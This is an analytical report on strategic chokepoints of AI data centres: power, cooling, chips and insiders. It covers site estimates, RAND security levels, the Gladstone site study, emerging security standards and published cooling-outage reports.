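# Strategic chokepoints of AI data centres: cooling, power, chips and insiders

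## What an AI data centre depends on, and what makes a dependency a chokepoint

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of graphics processing units (GPUs) or other accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculations. Companies use these chips to train AI models or run the models for users. The data centre needs electricity, cooling, network connections, control systems, staff and a long chain of suppliers. Security analysts call some of these dependencies strategic chokepoints because few parties control them, they are hard to replace in time, and whoever can cut them off or corrupt them gains leverage over a country's AI. Analysts disagree about which dependencies qualify, partly because they use the term loosely.

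The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. At the end of November 2026 its five largest were these:

| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
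| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

IT power is the electrical capacity of the computers alone, without cooling. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common accelerator, so the last column is not a count of chips. Colossus 2 has 474,700 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips and some older B200s, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), which puts the cost of the site at $47.2 billion and that of Prometheus at $25.6 billion. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) puts the cost of the New Carlisle site at $39.3 billion. All three costs work out at about $38 million per megawatt, which suggests that Epoch AI derives cost from power, so an error in the power estimate would carry over to the cost. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that its power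 figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. On 27 November it raised its figure for Colossus 2 by nearly a third in a single revision, which changed the order at the top of the ranking.

The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overhead. By comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

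### One kilowatt-hour, from the grid to the outside air

*EasyRider* (2026), a study of power swings during AI training, describes a layout in which electricity arrives from the utility at 13.8 kilovolts. A transformer in an on-site substation lowers the voltage to 480 volts in the United States or 400 in Europe and Asia. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, traces the path from there. The current passes through an uninterruptible power supply, which stores energy to keep the computers running during a short grid fault, and then through distribution units to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. If the fault lasts, backup generators have to take over, and the site then depends on fuel.

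Inside a conventional rack, power supplies turn the alternating current into direct current at 48 volts, and converters beside the chips lower the voltage to about one volt. At 48 volts, a 100-kilowatt rack needs more than 2,000 amperes, and a one-megawatt rack would need about 20,000. Designers are therefore moving to about 800 volts inside the rack, which requires new converters and protective equipment and so changes some of the parts a data centre depends on.

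Nearly all the electricity an accelerator uses turns into heat. Moving air used to be enough to carry that heat away, but it struggles with denser racks. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) puts the next generation of AI racks at up to 130 kilowatts each, nearly 19 times the 2021 level. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) sorts liquid cooling methods by how close the coolant comes to the chip. A rear-door heat exchanger cools the hot air as it leaves the rack. A cold plate sits directly on the chip and has liquid running through it. Immersion cooling submerges the whole server in a fluid that does not conduct electricity. Not all large sites use liquid cooling. Amazon cools its New Carlisle site, like many of its other data centres, directly with outside air.

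In a liquid-cooled data centre, pumps carry the warm liquid away from the racks, but the heat still has to leave the building. A cooling tower removes it by evaporating water into the air. A dry cooler blows air over closed pipes, which avoids evaporation but cannot cool the water to as low a temperature. When the outside air is too warm for either, a chiller, in effect a large refrigerator, has to help. Zhang and colleagues simulated these systems with weather data from 57 cities. With cooling towers, a site in any climate zone could do without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year if its racks accepted water at 33 °C. With dry coolers, the water had to be as warm as 49 °C for the same result. The towers used between 0.38 and 2.63 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, depending on climate and water temperature. At those rates, computers drawing 100 megawatts around the clock would use up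 0.9 to 6.3 million litres a day. A site with towers therefore needs a water supply, while one with dry coolers needs chillers or chips that tolerate warm coolant.

All this also uses power. Epoch AI assumes that at peak a site draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers.

The electricity would be wasted if the accelerators could not exchange data. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describe fast links between the accelerators within a rack, a second fast network between racks, and an access zone that connects the system to the outside world. Other zones hold the stored data and the software administrators use to manage the machines. The draft covers only this computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson write that full security must also cover the site perimeter, the building, the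 supply chain, the personnel, and the operational technology (OT), meaning the computers and controllers that run physical plant such as pumps, chillers and switchgear. These are easy to overlook because no AI calculation runs on them, but the cooling stops if its controllers fail, and technicians are needed to repair it.

Each of these parts has suppliers, who have their own suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace links between about 9,700 organisations. It places four firms far upstream: the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes chips that others design, and the Dutch firm ASML, which builds chipmaking machines. A shock that far upstream can reach every organisation downstream, including many that have never signed a contract with any of the four.

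### Four tests for a chokepoint

Only some of a data centre's dependencies are chokepoints. The concept comes from political science, where *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines how states use global economic networks to coerce others. Firms seeking efficiency tend to build these networks around a few hubs, which everyone else comes to rely on. A state with authority over a hub can then watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect).

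One of Farrell and Newman's two cases is SWIFT, the service through which banks send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, so a bank without access had almost no alternative, and the United States and its allies together had the legal means to deny access. Authority over a hub is not enough by itself. The United States also has authority over important internet hubs, but Farrell and Newman judged that it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries out of the network. They distinguished their idea from two older sources of power: the size of a country's market, and bilateral dependence, where one country buys a good from another and has no other supplier. Their idea also doesn't cover ordinary commodities with many suppliers.

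Writers on AI data centres use the word more widely. A saboteur with no legal authority over a plant can still stop its output, and a supplier can corrupt a part instead of withholding it. Four tests carry the idea over to physical equipment:

1. Few suppliers or few sites provide the thing.
2. No substitute can take its place quickly.
3. Restoring it takes longer than stocks last.
4. Some party is able to deny it or corrupt it.

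Stocks such as batteries, tanks of water or spare chips can cover the loss of a supply until it is restored. If restoring the supply takes *R* days and stocks last *S* days, the user goes without for *R* − *S* days, or not at all if *S* is larger. A loss that takes an hour to repair can therefore do more harm than one that takes a month, if stocks cover the month but not the hour.

A dependency gives a party leverage only if that party can deny access to it. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage that an actor draws from its position in a network. An earthquake may close a factory for a year, but nobody can bargain with the threat of one. The party that can deny access need not be foreign or hostile. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 a utility authority near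 Detroit suspended the water supply to a data centre for 12 months.

A bottleneck is a scarce input that slows building or operation, whether or not anyone can use it as leverage. The clearest example is the grid connection. Song and colleagues put the construction of a data centre at 18 to 36 months and the grid work at 5 to 10 years. In their comparison of regions, the wait from planning to connection ranges from two years in Mumbai to ten in Amsterdam and Tokyo. These waits severely constrain AI, but in most places they result from queues, permits and equipment shortages rather than a rival's actions. Cen and colleagues, like many others, mention bottlenecks and chokepoints together, describing both as things that arise when few actors control a flow. Treating the two as the same makes every delay look like a source of leverage.

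In engineering, a single point of failure is a part whose failure alone stops the whole system. Whether a part is one depends on the system's layout, regardless of the market for the part. A valve through which all the coolant passes would be a single point of failure even if a hundred firms made it and a new one cost fifty dollars. Adding a second valve would fix the problem without any need for foreign policy.

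### A transformer, a pump and a chip plant

Replacing a failed large transformer can take years. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) says delivery times have risen from under a year to more than four years, but elsewhere says they "exceed two years". Its underlying figures come from 2023 and 2024, so the exact number deserves little weight. The evidence for an increase is solid enough, since Song and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency's finding that average lead times for large transformers, from order to delivery, roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024.

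Whether this makes the transformer a chokepoint depends on whether the site is already running. For a site under construction, the wait is a bottleneck that delays the owner and everyone else in the queue. A running site that loses its transformer and has neither a spare nor another route for the power is worse off, because it has no substitute and no stock to draw on. Supply is concentrated, but no single supplier controls it. The institute counts two US plants able to build the largest units it considers and puts China's share of the world's transformer steel at over 70%. A Chinese export ban on that steel would give China real leverage, though this would be closer to what Farrell and Newman call bilateral dependence. Even so, losing one transformer disables at most one site, and a country with dozens of sites keeps the rest. Transformers would be a national chokepoint only if many were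 lost at once or supply were cut for years. Solid-state transformers, which do the same job with power electronics, might one day offer a substitute, but Lee and colleagues say their reliability must improve first.

If a cooling pump fails and a spare is ready to start, the spare takes over within the ride-through time, the period for which equipment can keep running after its cooling or power stops. The operator then orders a replacement. Such a pump fails every test for a chokepoint except possibly the last, since someone could break it but would gain nothing by doing so. Without the spare, the pump may be a single point of failure, but it is not a chokepoint unless replacements are also scarce. The spare helps only if it is not affected by the same fault as the first pump. If both pumps rely on the same faulty controller, the controller is the part to worry about.

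A plant that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, which is close to TSMC's position, passes all four tests. There are one or very few such sites, a rival plant takes years to build, and no buyer holds years of spare chips. The state with legal authority over the plant could stop its output, as could another state able to block its shipments or damage it. Such a plant is the nearest thing in the field to Farrell and Newman's hub.

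Its effect would be slow, however, because accelerators already installed keep working when the plant stops. The world's installed chips are themselves a kind of stock, and the loss would take away only growth. On the recent trend, a fourteen-month stop would set back the record for the largest site by two doublings, a factor of four, if nothing else had slowed it first. A power cut, by contrast, stops the computers almost at once when the batteries and generators give out, but they usually restart in well under a year.

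### Availability, integrity and confidentiality

The harms described so far are mostly losses of availability, where a system stops running. Security engineers also protect integrity, which means that nobody has altered the system, and confidentiality, which means that its secrets stay secret. In *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) worries about attacks that take AI systems offline, but worries more about those that leave a system apparently working well while malicious code spreads through it. ARI also expects foreign adversaries to try to copy the most capable models.

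Electricity, cooling and water affect availability almost exclusively. Cutting off a company's water, for example, does not expose its secrets. The controllers that run the cooling are first a risk to integrity, because they can report a false temperature, and the site may lose availability as a result. Cutting a network connection threatens availability, eavesdropping on it threatens confidentiality, and altering its traffic threatens integrity.

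Chips belong in more than one category of threat, which often causes confusion. A supplier can threaten availability, mainly of future capacity, by withholding chips, or integrity by delivering tampered ones. Tampering also threatens confidentiality if it lets data out. Staff can threaten all three, because the access a technician needs to repair a machine may also let them stop it, change it or copy data from it. The most valuable data to copy are a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND, a US research institute, ranks defences into five Security Levels by the attackers they can probably withstand.

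Comparing restoring time with stocks works best for losses of availability. People notice a power failure immediately, so restoring time can be counted from when it happens. A hidden alteration may go unnoticed for months, and spare parts from the same supplier may carry it too, so having plenty of spares may not help. Restoring time doesn't apply to stolen model weights, because the owner still has the original and the thief keeps the copy.

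### Where the evidence comes from

Some researchers visit sites and interview the people who run them. Others calculate how fast equipment overheats, or collect outage reports, equipment orders and records of grid incidents. Researchers use trade data and market shares to study chips, laboratory tests to study tampering, and court cases and surveys to study insiders. The strikes of 2026 supplied wartime cases. Research on threats that nobody has yet carried out relies mainly on deterrence theory, which is based more on argument than observation. Nearly all of this work uses public documents, which have gaps. Cen and colleagues warn that their documents leave out private deals. Their search also began from 36 providers of AI models, so it has less information on firms further removed from those providers, including many makers of chips and equipment.

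## What site visits and expert interviews conclude

No single calculation covers the security of a whole facility, so analysts ask people who have defended or attacked similar places. Several analysts use a scale from RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts about how someone might steal a model's weights. Fourteen worked for leading AI companies, and six worked in national security for the government. The others were security specialists from industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats.

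### RAND's Security Levels

RAND sorted attackers into five categories by skill and resources. It then listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and asked the experts to rate, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how likely each kind of attacker would be to succeed in a single operation. RAND generally put each defence in the lowest Security Level whose attackers had more than a low chance of using the method it blocks.

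| Level | Attackers a system can probably withstand | Some of the defences RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyist hackers and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, restricted and logged visits |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Sweeps for hidden devices, two independent layers of security |
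| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage for weights, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades. SL4 attackers work for capable states too, but those states can run SL4 operations more than 100 times a year.

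RAND's scores are for a single attempt, but a state that can tolerate frequent failure doesn't need a very good method. If a method works 2% of the time, a hundred independent attempts have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of at least one success.

The scores are also less precise than a five-point scale suggests. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some answered in words or ranges, so RAND estimated the centre of opinion. It generally assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences, which is easier to attack than a well-guarded data centre. RAND also discarded scores that known cases contradicted. This is sensible, but it probably removes more low scores than high ones, because a successful attack can prove that a method is feasible but an absence of known attacks can't prove that it is infeasible.

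For a study of chokepoints, the bigger limitation is that RAND studied only theft. It set integrity and availability aside, so a site's Security Level indicates how hard its weights are to steal, not how hard the site is to shut down. At SL3, RAND wants operators to monitor the whole supply chain, including air conditioners, but only to prevent theft. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scale to the ideas behind a model, but it also covers only confidentiality.

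### The Gladstone study

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines whether the United States could protect a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task. They spent a year on the study and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and executives of companies that build data centres. In November 2024, they and a team of former special forces and intelligence personnel toured a data centre that housed AI computers for large cloud companies. They published a redacted version of their findings in April 2025.

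The Harrises' best-known claim is that someone with $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months. It rests on two remarks. A special forces operator estimated that a strike on a key component would cost under $20,000 if the attacker had the necessary parts. The Harrises then asked the site's security lead how long it would take to get the facility running again, and the reply was, "A year? Six months at least." They redacted the method, the component and the rest of that reply, so outside engineers cannot check either estimate.

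The operator judged by eye that the strike would work, and the security lead estimated the repair time from knowledge of the site, but nobody tested either judgement. The repair estimate assumes that losing the component would stop everything and that no spare was at hand. If either assumption is wrong, the outage would be shorter, perhaps only days. The Harrises themselves expect that special government powers could considerably shorten the wait for key parts.

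The repair time estimate is easier to believe than the cost estimate. The Harrises found many critical components on back-order for several years, which is consistent with the evidence on large transformers. RAND's researchers warn that one more attack costs a state far less than the full amount, because the state has already paid for the people, tools and training. The operator's figure looks like this marginal cost. It may be about right for a state that already maintains such a team, but a group starting from nothing would probably have to spend much more.

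Comparing the $20,000 cost of the attack with the facility's $2 billion value also exaggerates the imbalance, since most of the facility would survive. If the owner expects to use it for five years, six idle months would waste a tenth of its value, or $200 million, plus the cost of repairs. The $200 million alone is 10,000 times the operator's estimate of the attack's cost. Even if the attack cost ten times that estimate, the loss would still be 1,000 times its cost.

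The Harrises call the weakness easy to fix. According to one operator, simple and cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack. The claim of a weakness therefore describes one site as it stood in November 2024, and operators who learned the details could have acted on them since. The Harrises are much more pessimistic about other threats. They think existing buildings probably cannot meet the standard for preventing the theft of secrets through stray electromagnetic signals, because the shielding has to be included at the design stage.

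China makes many of the generators and transformers that data centres need, and the Harrises predicted that delivery times for these would "lengthen mysteriously" as China kept more of them for its own AI sites. They added that buyers would see only ordinary delays and blame high demand. This makes the prediction very hard to test, because lead times for large transformers were already rising and a further rise would fit either explanation. Only evidence about where the manufacturers sent their output instead could settle it. The Harrises also worried that Chinese parts, or the management controllers on server boards, could carry hidden sabotage tools, a concern that is at least open to technical examination.

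### How others received it

In the TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Billy Perrigo writes that the Harrises told him the full version of the report had circulated inside the White House, which did not respond to his request for comment. A former OpenAI researcher had described two weaknesses that attackers could use to steal model weights, one of which the company had allegedly left open for months after staff raised it on an internal channel. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that it was not entirely clear what the claims referred to, that they appeared outdated, and that a board committee oversees a rigorous security programme.

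Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was more sympathetic. He pointed out that criminal gangs had already obtained Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable than those gangs. Allen's support and OpenAI's denial both concerned hacking and theft. Neither addressed the $20,000 strike, so they aren't evidence for or against that claim.

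The Harrises also told Perrigo that someone had attacked a particular component at a data centre similar to the one they visited, and that a successful attack would have shut the site down for months. If this is accurate, at least one attacker has seen the same opportunity. However, the account comes from the Harrises' own unnamed sources, so it does not independently confirm the claim.

### What expert judgement can establish

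Interviews are good evidence that a weakness exists. Someone who has disabled similar facilities needs only one workable method to be right, and the person responsible for the site can say whether a defence is in place. Interviews are much worse evidence of how many sites share the weakness or how likely an attack is. The Harrises toured a single site with people whose job is to find ways to destroy things, and such people will nearly always find a weakness.

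The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about weaker attackers, so their opinions may be most reliable there. Their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and the recruitment of staff as spies, which are the areas where most chokepoints lie, and they diverged more as the attackers became more capable. The experts still generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about particular methods.

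Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A short public record of attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety. Outsiders also have to take much of what the experts say on trust, because the cases that would confirm or refute it are secret.

One forecast from the Harrises' interviews was very probably wrong. In December 2024, a team at the US Department of Energy told them that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt of power in one place within the next couple of years. The Harrises disagreed and thought three to five gigawatts possible with gas turbines. By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's estimates put two sites above one gigawatt for the computers alone, although no site had come near three. The Harrises guessed that the officials had considered only low-carbon power. If so, the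 officials may have given a sound answer to a narrower question than the Harrises had in mind. The same could also have happened when the security lead estimated the repair time.

### Theft, tampering and gaps in existing standards

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. The institute's researchers looked for threats that are specific to AI hardware, require a state's abilities, or fall between the responsibilities of several suppliers. They singled out three neglected types of attack: reading secrets from a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions; tampering with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation; and smuggling model weights out of the building.

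The cheap strike that alarmed the Harrises is not on IAPS's list, perhaps because IAPS asked a different group, computer security experts, who think first about computers. The two studies overlap on tampering. IAPS calls the dependence on Chinese components a chokepoint that adversaries can exploit, and wants governments to map these components and move production to more trusted countries.

IAPS also explains why companies might leave known weaknesses open. A company that suffers a breach bears only part of the damage, while competitors and the country bear the rest, so it will tend to spend too little on prevention. This argument is reasonable for theft but weaker for sabotage, because the owner of a stopped data centre loses the use of a very expensive asset. IAPS proposes that companies share incidents and near misses with governments, which would help with both theft and sabotage and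 give experts evidence to check their estimates against. Most AI companies have no duty to report such events.

Security standards could in principle make up for weak incentives. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares the most widely used standards with the needs of a single-owner data centre that trains frontier models. It concludes that the standards work well in the environments they were designed for, but that these did not include AI training.

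The six gaps the foundation identifies come mostly from the way AI clusters work. Conventional security inspects the traffic that enters and leaves a building, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between the accelerators, in volumes too large for the usual monitoring tools. The network that administrators use to manage the machines reaches all of them, so a break-in there can spread across the cluster. Only a few firms sell the specialised hardware, so buyers have little power to demand better security. Existing standards rarely require enough protection against stray emissions. The foundation expects physical attacks and attacks on operational technology to matter more as state adversaries take an interest.

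The remaining gaps concern recovery. During training, operators regularly save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model from which they can resume after a failure. Saving them often and in several places reduces the work lost in an outage, but it also gives thieves more chances to steal a portable copy of the model. Responding to an intrusion involves a similar conflict, because stopping the cluster to investigate loses computing time, and an operator may hesitate to stop it on suspicion alone.

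### Starting from losses

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) starts with the losses that the owner wants to prevent, whereas most other work of this kind starts with what attackers could do. Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. The analyst lists the unacceptable losses, identifies the system conditions that could lead to them, and sets limits on every controller, human or machine, to prevent those conditions.

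Suppose an analyst wants to prevent the loss of a month of training, which could happen if accelerators run without coolant. The analyst might require the accelerators to shut themselves down before they overheat, whatever the pump controller reports. This rule protects against both sabotage and a worn bearing, so nobody has to estimate which is more likely or what the sabotage would cost. That helps when experts disagree so much about attackers. Someone still has to judge which losses count, though, and Comer and Young found that they could refine the analysis accurately only with specialists in the subject.

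One data centre design has fixed software, custom machines, no networking and very few people on site. It also runs intermittently and handles only work that can wait. The design was reached by sketching the steps that a data centre's work requires, removing every step and feature that could be spared, and setting constraints on the rest. Accepting these limits makes several chokepoints less dangerous, because a day without power is no longer a serious loss. A company that answers millions of users around the clock cannot accept them.

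RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a similar design for sites that run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. For the most critical components, engineers use formal methods to prove mathematically that each component behaves as specified. RAND places the design at SL5 and believes builders could start now with proven technology.

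The Harrises' interviewees were far less hopeful. A former operative of Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, called SL5 "really hard", and an AI security expert thought that even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a massive investment. The two views are compatible because the interviewees had the large clusters of leading AI companies in mind, while RAND's design gives up most of what makes such clusters useful. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response is a curious choice because responders need a system that is running when they call on it, and RAND designed the site for confidentiality and integrity. Its builders would have to plan separately for a loss of power or cooling.

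### The new standards

Thiergart and colleagues wrote version 0.1 of their SL5 standard in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose members include security engineers from leading AI labs. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It goes beyond RAND's original scale by aiming to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality.

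Most of the standard's detail is still about protecting secrets. It calls for a network with no outside connections, in which the most sensitive models sit in enclaves that are each confined to one facility. A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave means that a thief would need a long time to extract the weights, even if every other defence failed. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may make it infeasible to spread a training run across distant sites. That would reduce availability, because a lab that has to train in one place loses its progress when that place loses power.

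The draft's section on physical protection has three controls: escorts for visitors, double-door entrances and shielding against stray signals. None deals with cooling or backup power. But the draft only adds to a longer NIST catalogue of controls, and Thiergart and colleagues plan further versions. They started with measures that take years to arrange, such as building work and staff vetting. By that criterion, spare transformers seem to belong in the first version too.

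The standard and RAND's 2024 study do not confirm each other independently. The task force took its scale from RAND, and the acknowledgements in both documents include some of the same experts, among them the security chiefs Jason Clinton, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables. If those experts underrate threats to cooling and power, both documents will probably contain the same mistake.

RAND has meanwhile turned to a lower security level, SL3. Jair Aguirre of RAND gave a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 at a July workshop on AI data centre security held by NIST (2026). The 2024 version of SL3 already includes an insider threat programme and tests in which hired experts try to get into the building. SL3 is a more realistic goal for most operators than SL5. It also covers terrorist groups and disgruntled employees, who might well prefer stopping a site to stealing from it, so an SL3 standard would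 be a natural place for rules on availability.

NIST published its draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. Guo and Tomlinson describe data centres so large that hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly. One failed machine can halt a training run that has been going for weeks, so they recommend software that saves progress and works around the broken part. Operators therefore get constant practice in recovering from small failures, but this will not help them much if a whole building loses cooling.

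Guo and Tomlinson also use the word chokepoint, for the gateway through which all requests to an AI service pass. The defender can inspect everything there, which makes it closer to Farrell and Newman's panopticon than to a supply that someone could cut off. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that attacks on power and cooling systems can shut a service down, but they leave everything outside the computing environment to a separate effort. That work has at least begun, since the July workshop had sessions on operational technology, buildings, supply chains and staff.

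In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein points out that NIST guidance is voluntary at first but often becomes part of government contracts, as NIST's general catalogue of security controls did. If agencies adopt the finished guidance on computing before NIST completes the rest, their contractors could face detailed AI-specific rules for the servers but not for the pumps that cool them.

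## What calculations and outage reports show about cooling

The draft standards contain little about cooling, but engineers can calculate how long a rack lasts without it, and several operators have published reviews of their cooling failures.

### From air to liquid

In an air-cooled data centre, fans draw cold air through the servers. The air passes over metal fins on the chips, warms up and flows to cooling units, which transfer its heat, usually to chilled water. The units return the air to the racks, and the water carries the heat to the chillers or directly to outdoor equipment.

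In direct liquid cooling, coolant flows through a cold plate on each accelerator and then to a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet with pumps, filters and a heat exchanger. The heat exchanger transfers the heat through thin metal walls to a second loop of water, which carries it outside. The two loops are kept separate because dirt from the building's pipes could clog the narrow channels in the cold plates. Memory, power supplies and other parts often still need air, so many liquid-cooled halls have both systems.

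Air cools dense racks poorly because it holds so little heat. For the same rise in temperature, a cubic metre of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a cubic metre of air. Removing 120 kilowatts from a rack with a 10 °C rise in coolant temperature would take about 10 cubic metres of air per second, or less than 3 litres of water per second. Spreading the accelerators over more racks would make air cooling easier, but designers want them close together because the fastest links between them work best over short distances.

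Most data centres have no such racks. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), from an organisation that certifies data centres, found that racks of 4 to 5 kilowatts are still the most common and that only 24% of operators have any rack of 30 kilowatts or more. Nearly everything known about cooling failures therefore comes from sites much less dense than an AI data centre.

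### How long a rack lasts without cooling

If the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, the water in the loop absorbs the heat until it becomes too warm. The ride-through time is:

time = water mass × 4,186 J/kg·K × permitted temperature rise ÷ heat load

Warming one kilogram of water by 1 °C takes 4,186 joules. If a 120-kilowatt rack has 500 litres of water, which weigh 500 kilograms, and the water can safely warm by 10 °C, it can absorb 500 × 4,186 × 10 = 20.9 million joules. The rack gives off 120,000 joules a second, so without further cooling the water reaches that limit in 174 seconds, or about three minutes. Absorbing an hour's heat would take 10.3 cubic metres of water per rack. A site with 100 megawatts of such racks would need about 8,600 cubic metres, more than three Olympic swimming pools.

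This calculation applies only if the pumps have backup power. If they also stop, only the water already inside the rack can absorb heat. Ten litres of water, for example, would warm by 10 °C in 3.5 seconds. Backup power for the pumps and their controllers can therefore matter more than a bigger tank.

The three-minute estimate also assumes that the chips keep running at full power. In practice they slow down when they get hot, and halving the heat they produce doubles the time. If slowing down isn't enough, they switch off. Robb (2026), in *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds*, notes that even a brief interruption in cooling can make GPU systems slow down or shut down. So three minutes is closer to the time until the work stops than to the time until the hardware is ruined.

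Google Cloud (2026) reported that after a failure at a Dutch data centre in July 2026, the affected hall took about two hours to reach 44 °C, above the safe limit for the machines. Some storage systems had already shut themselves down after 68 minutes. The hall served ordinary cloud customers, and its lower heat density probably explains most of the difference from the three-minute estimate.

### What operators reported

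The best-documented failures differ in cause and in how long they lasted:

| Failure | What set it off | Services back after | Reported cost or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, London, July 2022 | Redundant cooling systems failed in record heat | 22 hours for most, 39 for the last | About 35% of one zone's virtual machines stopped |
| Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals, London, July 2022 | The same heat, at both data centres | Six weeks | £1.4 million; moderate harm to a patient |
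| Microsoft, Sydney, August 2023 | Voltage dip tripped chillers | Up to 46 hours | Heat damaged some components |
| CME exchange, near Chicago, November 2025 | Staff did not drain cooling towers before frost | More than 10 hours | Worldwide halt in futures trading |
| Google, Netherlands, July 2026 | Voltage dip stopped pumps | 15 hours | 29 or fewer customers of two services, plus storage users |

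In the Dutch case, a 3-millisecond voltage dip knocked a controller offline. The pumps did not restart, and the chillers, which still had power, shut down because no water was flowing. Construction work had taken the redundant cooling source out of service. Staff switched the pumps to manual control and later gave the controllers a portable battery supply. Cooling was fully back 4 hours and 41 minutes after the dip. Google promised to review the redundancy of the pump controls and to shut machines down faster when a hall overheats.

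A voltage dip after an electrical storm also set off Microsoft's failure in Sydney. The two affected halls had seven chillers, two of them on standby. Microsoft admitted, as quoted by Data Center Dynamics, that its night team of as few as three people was too small to restart the chillers in time, and it temporarily raised the team to seven. According to a later account in Data Center Dynamics, the temperature returned to normal 78 minutes after the chillers came back, and all the affected equipment had power again 100 minutes after that.

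Yet some services stayed offline for up to 46 hours, according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney*. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* explains part of the delay. So many storage machines had shut down or suffered heat damage that every copy of some customers' data was offline. Then a cluster with more than 250,000 databases failed during the recovery.

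A cooling failure stopped trading at CME, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, without any loss of power. CME rents space in a data centre owned by CyrusOne. In Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), CyrusOne blames staff and contractors who failed to follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. CME added that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail. Technical problems had begun about 12 hours before the outage, according to a confidential analysis described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME had a backup data centre near New York but did not switch to it because it expected the outage to be brief.

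Neither company's statement gave a total cost for the halt. The clearest financial consequence is that Goldman Sachs paused a $1.3 billion bond sale for CyrusOne. Citigroup noted that some leases let tenants leave after certain deficiencies, including cooling problems. CyrusOne changed its cold-weather procedures, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the company had added redundancy to the cooling systems.

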